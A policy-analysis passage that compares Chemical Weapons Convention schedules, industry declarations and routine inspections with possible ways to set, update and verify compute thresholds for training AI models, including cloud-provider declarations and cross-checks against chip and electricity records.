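Just over 27 months passed between the Salisbury attack and the listing of the Novichoks. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computing needed for a given level of AI performance. At that rate, the computing needed would fall by a factor of about 12 over the same period. At sixfold a year, it would fall by a factor of about 56.

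Both rates are uncertain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold drop each year, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The table applies that range, and the two round figures, to the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act.

| Assumed improvement | Factor over 27 months | FLOP that would then match 10^25 today |
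|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months (1.8 times a year) | 4 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| 3 times a year | 12 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| Halving every 5 months (5.3 times a year) | 42 | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| 6 times a year | 56 | 1.8 × 10^23 |

Even the slowest rate makes a large difference. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, using results up to 2023, but progress in a dangerous skill, such as finding flaws in software, could be faster or slower. A method that helps a very large model may also do little for a small one.

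Whether to raise or lower a threshold depends on what the regulator wants it to cover. Developers keep training larger models, so a fixed threshold covers more of them each year, including many that are no longer near the frontier. A regulator interested only in the most capable models would raise it, while one worried about a particular dangerous skill would lower it, because training a model with that skill takes less and less computing power.

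Two other developments weaken training compute as a measure, and adjusting the threshold wouldn't fix either. One is that a developer can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it, for example by having it work through a problem in many steps or produce several answers and choose the best. This extra compute doesn't count as training, and two customers can get very different abilities from the same model depending on how much they spend.

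A developer can also train a small model on the output of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in January 2025 that it had used about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model to train smaller models from other companies. A version with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, a word or fragment of a word. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens and the model went through them twice, the extra training would take about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a three-thousandth of the EU's threshold. Counting the small model's original training would raise the total but still leave out most of the work that went into the stronger model.

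A compute threshold does have one advantage over a schedule. Governments hesitated to list the Novichoks because an entry might help somebody make them, whereas publishing a number of operations reveals no dangerous information. Regulators would lose that advantage if they began listing particular training methods or data as dangerous.

### Faster ways to change a threshold

The European Commission has the quickest existing route. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, it can change the compute threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. It must consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law across the EU without national parliaments having to ratify it.

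It also helps that the Commission can designate individual models below the threshold, and that a panel of independent scientists can alert it to candidates. Designation brings an overlooked model under the same duties as models above the threshold, whereas the general purpose criterion can't bring an unlisted chemical under the duties that apply to listed ones.

California and New York rely on regular reviews. California's frontier model law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. New York's law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that must also report annually. A yearly review makes it harder for lawmakers to forget the subject, but in California only the legislature can change the law, and it doesn't have to follow the department's advice.

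The drug treaties may be a better guide for an international agreement. Russia cited them in its case against the 2021 decision because they contain lists that governments keep up to date. They also provide a faster way to update those lists. The World Health Organization assesses a substance and makes a recommendation, and then the 53 member governments of the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs vote on it. Under the 1961 treaty on narcotics, a simple majority is enough, and the decision binds each country when it receives notice. The 1971 treaty on psychotropic substances requires a two-thirds majority, and decisions normally take full effect 180 days after notice.

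An AI agreement could go further by letting a technical body set the threshold unless governments vote to overrule it. A single country's objection would then not cause a delay. When Russia objected to the joint Novichok proposal in April 2019, the proposal had to wait until the Conference met in November.

### What the slower route protects

Some of the Convention's delay is useful, because the 180 days before a change takes effect give governments time to amend their laws and companies time to learn what they must report. During the Novichok negotiations, the US Commerce Department asked businesses how the proposed entries would affect legitimate work, according to Costanzi and Koblentz. A cloud provider or AI developer would want the same chance to comment and prepare. A training run can take months to plan and carry out, and a company that began one lawfully could reasonably complain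 if a lowered threshold covered it halfway through.

Consent matters even more in a treaty. A country that agrees to inspections of training runs above 10^25 FLOP has not obviously agreed to inspections above 10^23, which would cover many more companies. Russia had its own reasons for opposing the 2021 decision, but its argument that new duties need new consent would appeal to many other governments, including the United States if the duties applied to American firms. If a technical body could lower the threshold without limit, some countries might refuse to join.

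Governments could settle part of this in advance by writing a formula into the agreement that lowers the threshold by a fixed factor each year. Everyone would have consented to the later numbers, and companies could plan for them. But the formula would depend on an assumed rate of progress. If the assumed rate was threefold a year and the true rate was sixfold, the threshold would be almost five times too high after 27 months. It would be safer to let a technical body correct the number within agreed limits, perhaps by up to a factor of ten, and require a vote of governments for anything larger.

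## What do chemical companies declare, and what could cloud providers declare?

A threshold is useful only if somebody reports the figures to compare with it. Chemical companies measure their own chemicals, and inspectors visit only a fraction of the sites in any year, so for most plants the OPCW has only the company's declaration.

### From the factory to The Hague

A hypothetical British factory blended 12 tonnes of a 65% thiodiglycol solution into ink during 2025. Under the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), a guide for National Authorities, only the weight of the chemical itself counts, rounded to three significant figures, so the factory declares 7.80 tonnes. That is enough to require a declaration under Schedule 2 but too little for a routine inspection.

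The factory reports to the UK National Authority, whose staff contact about 350 organisations a year and collect the figures through a secure online database, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The form follows the treaty text, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces. The factory gives its name, operator and address, the building where it handles the chemical, and whether the equipment there has other uses. It states how much of the chemical it produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, and for what purpose. If it sold some within Britain, it says whether the buyer was another manufacturer, a trader or something else, but it does not have to name the buyer.

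The National Authority sends this declaration to The Hague through the OPCW's secure exchange system and adds the 7.80 tonnes to Britain's national total. Both were due by 31 March 2026. Britain also had to report the factory's plans for 2026 by 1 November 2025. If a big order in June will take the factory to 11 tonnes for the year, it becomes open to inspection, and Britain must tell the OPCW of the change at least five days before the extra work begins.

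Other governments can ask the OPCW for part of the declaration, including the site's name, address, main activities and chemicals. The treaty does not entitle them to the quantities or the plant's capacity. American companies file with the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Its *The Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook* (2025) warns them that their confidential business information will go to the OPCW, although US law exempts some of it from public disclosure.

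### How much each class reports

For every class, declarations of past activities are due 90 days after the end of the year. The detail required and the notice of future plans vary by class.

| Class | Past year | Coming year |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Amounts produced, acquired, consumed, stored and traded | Detailed plans, at least 90 days before the year begins |
| Schedule 2 | Amounts produced, processed, consumed and traded, with purposes | Expected amounts and periods, at least 60 days before |
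| Schedule 3 | Production, as a range, with purposes | Expected production, as a range, at least 60 days before |
| OCPF | Types of product, number of plants, and production as a range | Nothing |

Declared plans for Schedule 2 chemicals can be fairly loose. The OPCW prefers to know the three-month period in which the work will happen, but a company does not necessarily have to list each production run. The rules are much stricter for Schedule 1 chemicals, and an American company that wants to open a new facility for more than 100 g of them must send BIS a technical description and a detailed diagram at least 200 days before it starts.

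The declaration form for other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) is the shortest and does not require the names of the chemicals. This saves companies work but makes mistakes hard to spot. A firm that buys the active ingredient of a pesticide and mixes it into a product may think that it "produces" the pesticide, although the Convention counts only chemicals made by a reaction. The OPCW usually discovers such an error when its inspectors arrive at the plant. According to OPCW guidance, these misreadings cause a large proportion of unnecessary OCPF inspections. The people drafting an AI form would face the same choice between requiring more information and making more unnecessary inspections.

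### Why national totals disagree

Each government also submits aggregate national data, the country's totals for every Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical. These cover production, imports and exports, and for Schedule 2 chemicals also processing and consumption. The government breaks down its trade by partner country but does not list companies or shipments. The reporting thresholds for trade apply to the whole country, so many small amounts can add up to a reportable total. In 2025, 253 British organisations supplied figures for the national totals, while nine submitted declarations for Schedule 2 sites and none for Schedule 3 sites.

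The OPCW can use trade data to check declarations without sending inspectors. If Germany declares exports of 50 tonnes of a chemical to Brazil, Brazil should declare imports of 50 tonnes from Germany. The numbers often differ. OPCW (2022) guidance calls these differences transfer discrepancies when the amounts exceed the declaration thresholds, and the OPCW handbook describes them as a major and long-standing problem.

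The causes are mostly mundane. A shipment may leave in December and arrive in January, so the two governments count it in different years. An importer of 100 tonnes of a mixture containing 40% triethanolamine should declare 40 tonnes, but a clerk may enter 100. Some countries used to name the port a cargo passed through instead of its destination, until voluntary guidelines in 2008 excluded transit from declarations. Traders and customs officers may not know they have anything to report.

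Some governments also lack the legal power to require companies to report. According to OPCW (2024), 68% of States Parties had full legislation on reporting transfers of Schedule 2 chemicals by July 2024, and 69% had it for Schedule 3. In the remaining countries, the National Authority may have to estimate transfers or rely on companies to report them voluntarily.

When totals disagree, the Technical Secretariat writes to both governments and asks them to compare records. Innocent errors are frequent, so a discrepancy is a reason to ask questions but weak evidence of wrongdoing. These errors also make the check less useful, since someone diverting a few tonnes could hope the gap would look like another clerical mistake.

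### Who files on time

By the deadline of 31 March 2026, 72 States Parties had filed declarations on activities in 2025, including six that reported having nothing to declare. For 2024, 76 had filed on time, and the total had reached 101 by March 2026, a year after the deadline, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

Many of the Convention's 193 members have no declarable industry and send nothing, so missing declarations don't show that most members are in breach. Of the 90 countries that declared some activity for 2024, 69 (77%) did so on time. This figure overstates compliance because it leaves out any country that had something to declare and never filed. Belgium missed the deadline for 2024 by one day and Kuwait by almost a year.

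Governments are more often on time when they declare planned activities than past ones, though fewer of them have to declare plans. Of the 24 countries with Schedule 1 facilities, 21 declared their plans for 2026 by the deadline of 2 October 2025, according to the OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025). For Schedules 2 and 3, 41 countries had filed by March 2026, 39 of them on time.

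The treaty sets no fine for filing declarations late. The Executive Council asks governments that expect to be late to explain why and say whether they want help. Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore gave such notice before the 2026 deadline. The Secretariat publishes the names of governments that filed on time. If an error or gap in a declaration leaves the Secretariat unsure whether it may inspect a site, it asks the government to clarify, sends a reminder after 60 days, and tells the Executive Council if there is still no reply after 90 days.

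If a government doesn't update its list of OCPFs, the OPCW assumes that nothing has changed, so its inspectors may travel to a plant that has closed. The OPCW now encourages governments to replace their whole list each year, and they do this for about 99% of these sites.

The declaration system started badly. In *Verification under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Manley (2002) recalls that only a few governments met the 30-day deadline for their first declarations, and almost all of those sent corrections. OPCW staff handled the confidential data on paper until late 2000 because they had no approved secure computer system. Governments also interpreted parts of the rules differently. A new AI agency should expect several years of poor data, and it would be sensible to agree on definitions and build the database before the first deadline.

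Annual reports on past activity would also be too slow for AI. A 90-day training run that began on 1 January 2026 would end on 31 March, and under the chemical timetable the report on it would be due a year later. The developer might have released the model and replaced it by then. Inspectors would therefore have to rely mainly on frequently updated reports of planned work.

### A declaration for a data centre

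An AI declaration could borrow the structure of the Schedule 2 form, but several companies would have to supply the information.

| Item | Who holds the information | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Cloud provider and the building's owner | Some sites do secret government work |
| Owner and operator | Cloud provider and landlord | One firm may own the building and another the chips |
| Chip count and type | Cloud provider | Rivals would like to know, and the number changes often |
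| Network | Cloud provider | Staff can reconfigure some connections in software |
| Power | Cloud provider, landlord and electricity supplier | Training and other work use the same supply |
| Large customers | Cloud provider | A reseller or shell company may hide the real user |
| Training runs above a threshold | Customer that trains the model | The provider sees only part of a run split between providers |
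| Planned expansions | Cloud provider for buildings and chips, customer for training | Plans reveal business strategy |

A cloud provider could fill in most of this form without looking at what its customers do. Declaring ranges instead of exact figures would protect some of the information's commercial value, as it does for Schedule 3 chemicals. A provider might declare "50,000 to 100,000 chips" and give the exact number only to its own government.

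Training runs are harder to declare. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers could keep records for regulators and help verify what customers report. It says a provider could often distinguish large-scale training from other work and estimate the computing used, based on technical data it mostly already has, such as the number of chips and the traffic between them. A regulator could then check the customer's figures against the provider's estimate. This would not show what the model was learning, and a customer could try to disguise its activity.

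The chip registry that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would help check the top half of the form, because a provider that declared 50,000 chips would have to explain why manufacturers' records showed 80,000 going to its sites. They also want checks on where chips are after they are sold. Only identity checks and records of use would help check the customer's part.

### What contracts and privacy law allow

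Cloud contracts usually promise confidentiality but let the provider disclose information when the law requires it. A reporting duty would therefore have to come from legislation. A voluntary scheme could put providers in breach of contract, and in the United States it might also be illegal. The Stored Communications Act limits when companies that offer computing or storage to the public can voluntarily give customer records to the government, and it protects the contents of customers' files more strongly.

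The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, so it generally doesn't restrict declaring a company's name and chip-hours. The name of the employee who manages the account is personal data, but a provider may process it to meet a legal obligation. Training data can include millions of people's personal details, which is a good reason to leave it out of the declaration.

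EU law could also restrict sending the figures abroad. The Data Act requires cloud providers to guard against foreign governments accessing non-personal data held in the EU when that access would conflict with European law. However, it recognises requests based on an international agreement, so a treaty could provide the legal basis.

A compromise on customers' names could also follow the chemical form. Companies could give the names to their own government, which would pass only totals and customer types to the international body. The national office would need the names to add up one customer's purchases from several providers. The customer who rented 4,000 chips from one company and then 4,000 from another would no longer escape notice if both companies were in the same country or the two governments compared their records.

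### What governments have tried

The most ambitious attempt at such reporting was a US rule that BIS proposed in September 2024, but it failed. Companies would have had to report every quarter on any training run above 10^26 FLOP and any cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second with fast enough connections, including those planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions about matters such as security and test results, and companies would have had 30 days to answer. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to have to report, so the burden on industry would have been small.

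The proposal depended on President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. A new president would find it harder to remove a treaty duty written into national law.

An earlier proposal, from January 2024, would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to identify foreign customers and verify who they were. They would also have had to report customers who used their services to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The reporting duty assumed that a provider could judge what a customer's model might do, whereas under the BIS proposal the developer would have answered that question. The Commerce Department had not finalised the customer rule when Biden left office. Trump's revocation of Biden's order removed the basis for the AI reports, but the identity checks rest on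 an older order that Trump signed in January 2021. The limits on Chinese customers that the department announced in November 2026 make identity checks more important, since data centres need to know customers' nationality to decide whom to refuse.

The European Union has the closest thing to a working declaration for training runs. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The Commission's guidelines let a developer estimate that compute from the number of chips, their speed, the length of the run and the share of their capacity used. Cloud providers do not have to confirm the developer's notice.

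A separate European law requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report each year on their energy use, under rules that the Commission adopted in 2024 to improve efficiency. A site with a few hundred AI chips could meet this threshold. The report includes the owner, location, floor area, power demand and water use, but the Commission publishes only combined figures. Operators do not have to report the number of AI chips or the names of customers, so Europe has the beginnings of a site declaration and a training declaration, but nothing that connects them.

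California's frontier model law took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety policies, report serious incidents to the state, and regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state learns more about danger from this information than it would from a chip count, but the law does not require developers to list their training runs or data centres.

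### Checking the sum

If the provider declares its chips and the customer declares its training run, somebody can check one against the other. Suppose a provider rents out 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each can perform 10^15 operations a second, and the customer says that training used 40% of their capacity. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the calculation is:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

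A developer's declaration of a 3 × 10^26 FLOP run would be consistent with the provider's declaration. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would require either 64% of the chips' capacity or about 145 days, and the regulator could reasonably ask which. A run of 10^27 FLOP would be impossible on those chips, because they could perform at most 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in the time. Either the developer used other chips or one of the figures was wrong.

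A declared run of 3 × 10^25 is more troubling, because it would account for only a tenth of the expected work. The chips might have been idle, or the rest of the work might have gone to failed experiments, answering users' questions, or a second, undeclared model. The regulator could not tell which from the sum alone, and would need the provider's records of use or a visit.

A provider could also hide small runs in the uncertainty about how heavily its chips were used. Each percentage point of capacity over the 90 days equals about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. By declaring 41.3% instead of 40%, the provider could conceal a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and no regulator could object to such a small difference. Hiding a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 13 percentage points, which a regulator with good records might notice. The check is far better at catching false claims about the largest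 runs than at finding moderately large ones.

Newer chips can be more than twice as fast as the ones in this example, and a less precise number format can roughly double the speed again. If a provider declares "100,000 chips" without the chip model and number format, an estimate of their computing power could be off by a factor of four or more.

Electricity use can help reveal a false chip count. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need roughly 140 megawatts. A site that declared 30,000 such chips but drew 140 megawatts would have to explain the difference. The power company has no obvious reason to help the provider hide chips, and its meter covers all the machines, including any the provider didn't declare.

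Independent records are especially important when a company is both cloud provider and developer. Google, for instance, trains its models in its own data centres on chips it designs. If it filed both the provider's and the developer's declarations, it could easily make them agree, so chip manufacturers and electricity suppliers would have to provide records to check them against.

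## What happens in a routine inspection of a chemical plant, and what has it found?

In a routine inspection, inspectors compare a company's declaration with its records and with what they can see at the plant. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells American companies that there is no pass or fail grade. The inspectors write a report, and the company and its government correct any errors in the declaration.

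The notice, the time limit and the aims depend on the class of site.

| Class | Minimum notice | Time limit | What inspectors try to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours | None in the treaty | Declared amounts are right and suit the stated purpose, nobody has diverted any, and the site makes no other Schedule 1 chemicals |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | 96 hours | Declared amounts are right, nobody has diverted any, and there are no Schedule 1 chemicals |
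| Schedule 3 and OCPF | 120 hours | 24 hours | Activities match the declaration, and there are no Schedule 1 chemicals |

The 24-hour notice period for Schedule 1 sites ends when inspectors reach the country, while the notice periods for other sites end when they reach the plant. Sites with less dangerous chemicals get more warning and shorter visits. But inspectors look for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals at every site, because a plant that declares only a solvent could also be making a nerve agent.

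### From the phone call to the factory floor

If the hypothetical British ink factory won its big order and used 11 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2026, it would become open to inspection. A visit in 2027 would follow the steps in *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the UK National Authority's guide for British firms.

In Britain, the National Authority phones the factory as soon as the OPCW's notice arrives. Usually two to four inspectors fly into one of six designated airports, where officials check their passports, equipment and the mandate signed by the Director-General. The inspectors must reach the factory within 12 hours of landing, and a government escort team stays with them throughout.

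The company first briefs the inspectors. The briefing can last up to three hours, though one is usually enough, and doesn't count towards the 96-hour limit. The inspectors know little about the factory before this, because the declaration doesn't describe its manufacturing processes. Staff explain the layout of the site, where they store and use thiodiglycol, and what other scheduled chemicals they keep. They also raise any worries about commercial secrets. A thorough briefing can shorten the visit.

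The inspectors may then take a quick tour before agreeing a plan with the company and the escorts. They will want to see the building where workers blend the ink, as well as the control room, warehouse, laboratories, waste treatment area and any disused plant. They can question staff and watch somebody count the stock, but they don't operate the equipment themselves. The treaty lets them work around the clock, but they try to keep to the factory's normal hours.

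Inspectors try to rule out Schedule 1 chemicals by looking for the precautions that someone making them would need. BIS's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* gives examples such as armed guards, blast protection, decontamination equipment, and a medical room ready to treat people exposed to such chemicals. The materials used in the process equipment can also be a clue. These signs prove little by themselves, since American plants often have some of them for ordinary safety reasons. Staff may just have to explain why they are there.

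### Balancing the books

The inspectors then check the company's figures. For a Schedule 2 site, they review the past three calendar years and the current year to date. They start with the annual total on the declaration and trace it back to selected batch sheets, delivery notes and invoices.

The main test is a material balance, which compares what came in with what went out or stayed. The ink factory's balance for 2026 might look like this:

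3.0 tonnes in stock + 10.5 tonnes bought = 11.0 tonnes blended + 2.4 tonnes left + 0.1 tonnes unexplained

The missing 0.1 tonnes might be residue in drums or waste from a spoiled batch, and the inspectors would ask for the records. It is less than 1% of the thiodiglycol the factory handled, so measurement error could also explain it. But 100 kg of a mustard gas precursor is a useful amount for someone making a weapon. The method is much better at catching large diversions than small ones.

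Checks at Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs are lighter and cover only the previous year and the current year to date. The UK National Authority tells companies to expect a material balance at Schedule 3 sites, whereas BIS says that spot checks of production logs and similar records should be enough, since the declaration gives only a range. At an OCPF, inspectors check the total output and the types of product. They also ask for documents showing who owns and operates the site. A plant site is the area under one operator, so these documents help establish which buildings the inspectors may enter.

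### Testing a sample without learning the recipe

Inspectors also occasionally test for scheduled chemicals, mostly at Schedule 2 sites, and usually bring two extra inspectors when they do. The factory's staff take the sample while the inspectors watch. The inspectors prefer to test it on site with their own equipment, which requires a laboratory of about 20 square metres. If neither the factory nor another local site has room, the sample may go to an OPCW-approved laboratory, but the UK National Authority treats this as a last resort.

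The usual instrument is a gas chromatograph connected to a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph separates the sample into its components. The spectrometer breaks each component's molecules into fragments and measures their masses, which form a pattern that helps identify the chemical. A computer compares these patterns with a library of scheduled chemicals and related compounds. The inspectors can set the software to display only the matches, which would keep a secret ingredient in the ink off the screen.

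This is a good way to protect a recipe, but it limits what inspectors can find. If the library contains only listed chemicals, the test will miss any unlisted poison, which before June 2020 would have included the Novichoks.

Sampling can catch what a check of paperwork would miss, because chemicals leave traces that are hard to remove. A company with five days' notice could rewrite a logbook more easily than it could clean every pipe. In August 2025, eight months after the Syrian government fell, inspectors took a sample at an undeclared site in Syria that contained a chemical warfare agent and its decay products, according to the OPCW.

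### The signed report

After the checks, the inspectors have up to 24 hours to write their preliminary findings. The company and its National Authority read the draft, correct mistakes and point out commercial secrets. The inspectors and the National Authority then sign two copies, and the company also receives a copy. British officials make sure that the inspectors erase their computers' hard drives before leaving and take no documents without the factory's consent.

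The lead inspector discusses the findings with supervisors in The Hague and may change the report. The final version usually reaches the British authorities within two weeks. The company can compare it with the preliminary report and comment, though companies and officials seldom suggest changes at this stage.

### Who may see the information

The Convention's Confidentiality Annex requires the OPCW to ask only for the information it needs and to take as little as possible away from a plant. Staff may see confidential data only if their work requires it, and they sign secrecy agreements that continue for five years after they leave. If there is a leak, the Director-General must investigate, and can discipline staff or, in serious cases, waive their legal immunity. But under the annex the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a company that lost a valuable secret could not expect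 compensation from it.

The OPCW classifies information as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected. A British company agrees the level of its inspection report before anyone signs it, and the UK National Authority recommends the same level as for the declaration. Indian officials treat inspection reports as highly protected, according to the National Authority CWC's *Verification*. The OPCW applies these labels strictly. In its annual report for 2024, the OPCW (2025) counts eight countries that declared chemical weapons but names only seven, because the eighth has classified its own name as highly protected. It is widely known to be South Korea.

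A Confidentiality Commission of 20 independent experts can settle disputes over breaches of confidentiality. According to the OPCW, it hears cases between a State Party and the organisation, between two States Parties that choose to use it, and any that the Conference refers to it. A company would therefore have to persuade its government to take up its complaint. In 2016, 19 years after its creation, the Commission had still not received a dispute (OPCW, 2016). Its members practise on invented cases, and the 2024 exercise covered conciliation and arbitration, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024).

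### What the plant can hide

Companies do much of the work of protecting their secrets. Before a visit, they can black out irrelevant parts of records, clear papers from desks, cover sensitive equipment and log off computers. They can plan a route that avoids a secret process, or limit how many inspectors enter a room. The Bureau of Industry and Security also suggests leaving sensitive equipment in place and leading inspectors past it without drawing attention to it. The company has to identify its secrets in advance, because the US government treats information as confidential only if the company has said it is.

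Another technique, random selective access, gives the inspectors some choice over what they see. A company with forty filing cabinets might let them pick one, then remove unrelated secrets from its files before the inspectors read them. The inspectors see only a fraction of the paperwork, but the company doesn't know in advance which fraction.

All these methods could also hide a violation. The main protection is that a company must still show that it is complying, however much it conceals. If the inspectors can't see enough to rule out Schedule 1 production, they can say so in their report, which is serious for the country concerned. The UK National Authority advises companies to use these methods sparingly, because routine use makes inspectors suspicious and leads to more questions.

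### Have secrets leaked?

The best-known breaches of confidentiality at the OPCW came from its investigations of chemical attacks. Confidential documents from the investigation of a suspected attack in the Syrian town of Douma in 2018 became public. An OPCW inquiry blamed two former inspectors for "deliberate and premeditated breaches", according to Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW’s Director-General Shares Report Findings with States Parties*. Their supporters regard them as whistleblowers who thought the OPCW had suppressed doubts about the attack.

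Governments have tried to get the OPCW's information too. Russian agents tried to hack its wifi, according to Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious*. Russia also secretly obtained a Swiss laboratory's report on the Salisbury samples, and its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, quoted from it at a news conference. The OPCW still faces attacks on its computers, and in the months before March 2026 it blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails and an advanced malware campaign.

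None of these cases involved a factory's secrets, which is encouraging after nearly three decades of industry inspections. But such a leak could have happened without becoming public. A company whose process turned up at a rival might never learn how it got there, or might find out and prefer to keep quiet.

### What inspectors usually find

The UK National Authority's guide explains the three ways the OPCW marks discrepancies. One is "gather further information", which inspectors would use if the ink factory had declared an old address. The company would normally correct the address in its next declaration. Such discrepancies are common, especially at OCPFs and on first visits. They include the wrong owner, the wrong number of plants and the wrong code for a type of product.

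If the factory also used another Schedule 2 chemical in declarable amounts and had not declared it, the inspectors would record an "issue requiring further attention". The company and the National Authority would have to correct and resubmit the declaration. The UK National Authority says there are relatively few of these issues worldwide.

The most serious finding inspectors can record is an "uncertainty". They might record one if a plant had lost a year's records, making it impossible to calculate a balance, or if it had refused to open a building. Uncertainties are very rare. One gives every other State Party reason to suspect that the country may be breaking the treaty, and a British company responsible for one could face prosecution.

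Britain received five inspections in 2025, three of them at OCPFs, and none left an unresolved issue, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. One of the three OCPF inspections included sampling, as had one of six in 2024. The department has an interest in reporting good results, however, because its stated objective in these visits is to demonstrate that Britain complies.

American and Indian officials publish less about results. BIS advises companies on recurring problems, such as how to draw the boundary of a plant site, but doesn't publish a count of errors. India had received 383 industry inspections by June 2024. Its National Authority breaks them down by year and class but doesn't report what the inspectors found. Outsiders can't calculate how often declarations are wrong or compare one country's record with another's.

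The British, American and Indian authorities describe no case in which inspectors caught a company diverting chemicals to a weapons programme. Companies may rarely try, the visits may deter those that would, or inspectors may have missed some cases. But the common findings show that inspectors read the records closely enough to notice a wrong product code, so a company hiding several missing tonnes would need convincing false paperwork.

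### Weapons that Syria did not declare

Syria joined the Convention in 2013 to avoid American air strikes after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. US intelligence estimated that the attack killed more than 1,000 people. Syria declared 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026), and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation then destroyed.

The OPCW soon doubted that Syria had declared everything. From 2014 a special team questioned Syrian officials about gaps in the declaration and eventually identified 26 unresolved issues, only seven of which had been settled by March 2026. In 2018 inspectors found a Schedule 2 chemical in a sample from a military research centre, and Syria gave no adequate explanation. OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine after Syria joined the treaty, and in 2021 the other members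 suspended Syria's voting rights.

The hidden weapons became known only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new government let inspectors visit undeclared sites and interview experts from the old programme. By July 2025 the OPCW had "no doubt" that the previous authorities had tried to mislead it. More than 100 locations may have been part of the programme.

In May 2026 inspectors in Syria found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In June Syria added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions to its declaration, its foreign minister said in Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed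 in Syria under its supervision since 2014, according to The Times of Israel's *Syria has started destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials, UN envoy says*.

The search continues. In early November inspectors identified more equipment that was probably for making or using chemical weapons, according to *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*, a report by Syria's state news agency, SANA.

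Evidence can disappear even under a cooperative government. In August 2025, experts from Syria's former chemical weapons programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The inspectors postponed a visit because the area wasn't safe, and asked the Syrian authorities to protect the cylinders. When they arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said the next day that somebody had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard, the inspectors found parts that may have come from the cylinders.

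### Russia's verified stockpile

The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. The Novichok attack in Salisbury took place less than six months later. Russia denies responsibility for the attack and for Navalny's death in prison.

The OPCW has not resolved the dispute. Its members have given it standing authority to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, but it would need a new decision to do the same in any other country. If the accusations are true, Russia passed the verification of its declared stockpile while keeping the ability to make weapons that it had not declared.

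### Did routine inspection fail?

The Convention has fallen short of its own aim. In the preamble, the parties declare that they are determined to "exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons". Syria kept a hidden arsenal through eleven years of membership and used chemical weapons on its own people. Routine inspectors are supposed to confirm that Schedule 1 chemicals are absent, but they check only declared sites, where a government planning an attack is least likely to keep those chemicals. Regular good reports from these sites could give other governments a false sense of security.

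Defenders of routine inspection say it is meant to deter governments and companies from diverting chemicals out of declared industry, not to find secret state programmes. Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, points out that inspectors follow the declarations, which governments base on the convention's schedules of chemicals. A state can therefore avoid inspection by leaving a site out of its declaration or by using an unlisted chemical.

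The narrower purpose is still worthwhile. In the 1980s Iraq made mustard agent from thiodiglycol bought in bulk from foreign companies. A producer that wanted to supply such a programme secretly today would have to make three years of stock, sales and production records agree, then show them to inspectors who had chosen which batches to examine. The producer could still do it, but more employees would have to know.

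The defence describes more accurately what routine inspection can do, and the munitions found in Syria in 2026 were at undeclared sites. But it can't be accepted without limits, because if every uneventful visit counts as successful deterrence and every hidden weapon falls outside the inspectors' remit, no evidence could show that inspection had failed. A fairer test would be whether inspectors notice large discrepancies at the plants they visit. Their record of finding small errors suggests that they would, at least for amounts measured in tonnes. A material balance can't detect an amount as small as the contents of the perfume bottle in Amesbury.

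The same limit would apply to AI. Visits to declared data centres could make it harder for a company to hide a very large training run there, but a government with a secret cluster would leave it off the declaration.

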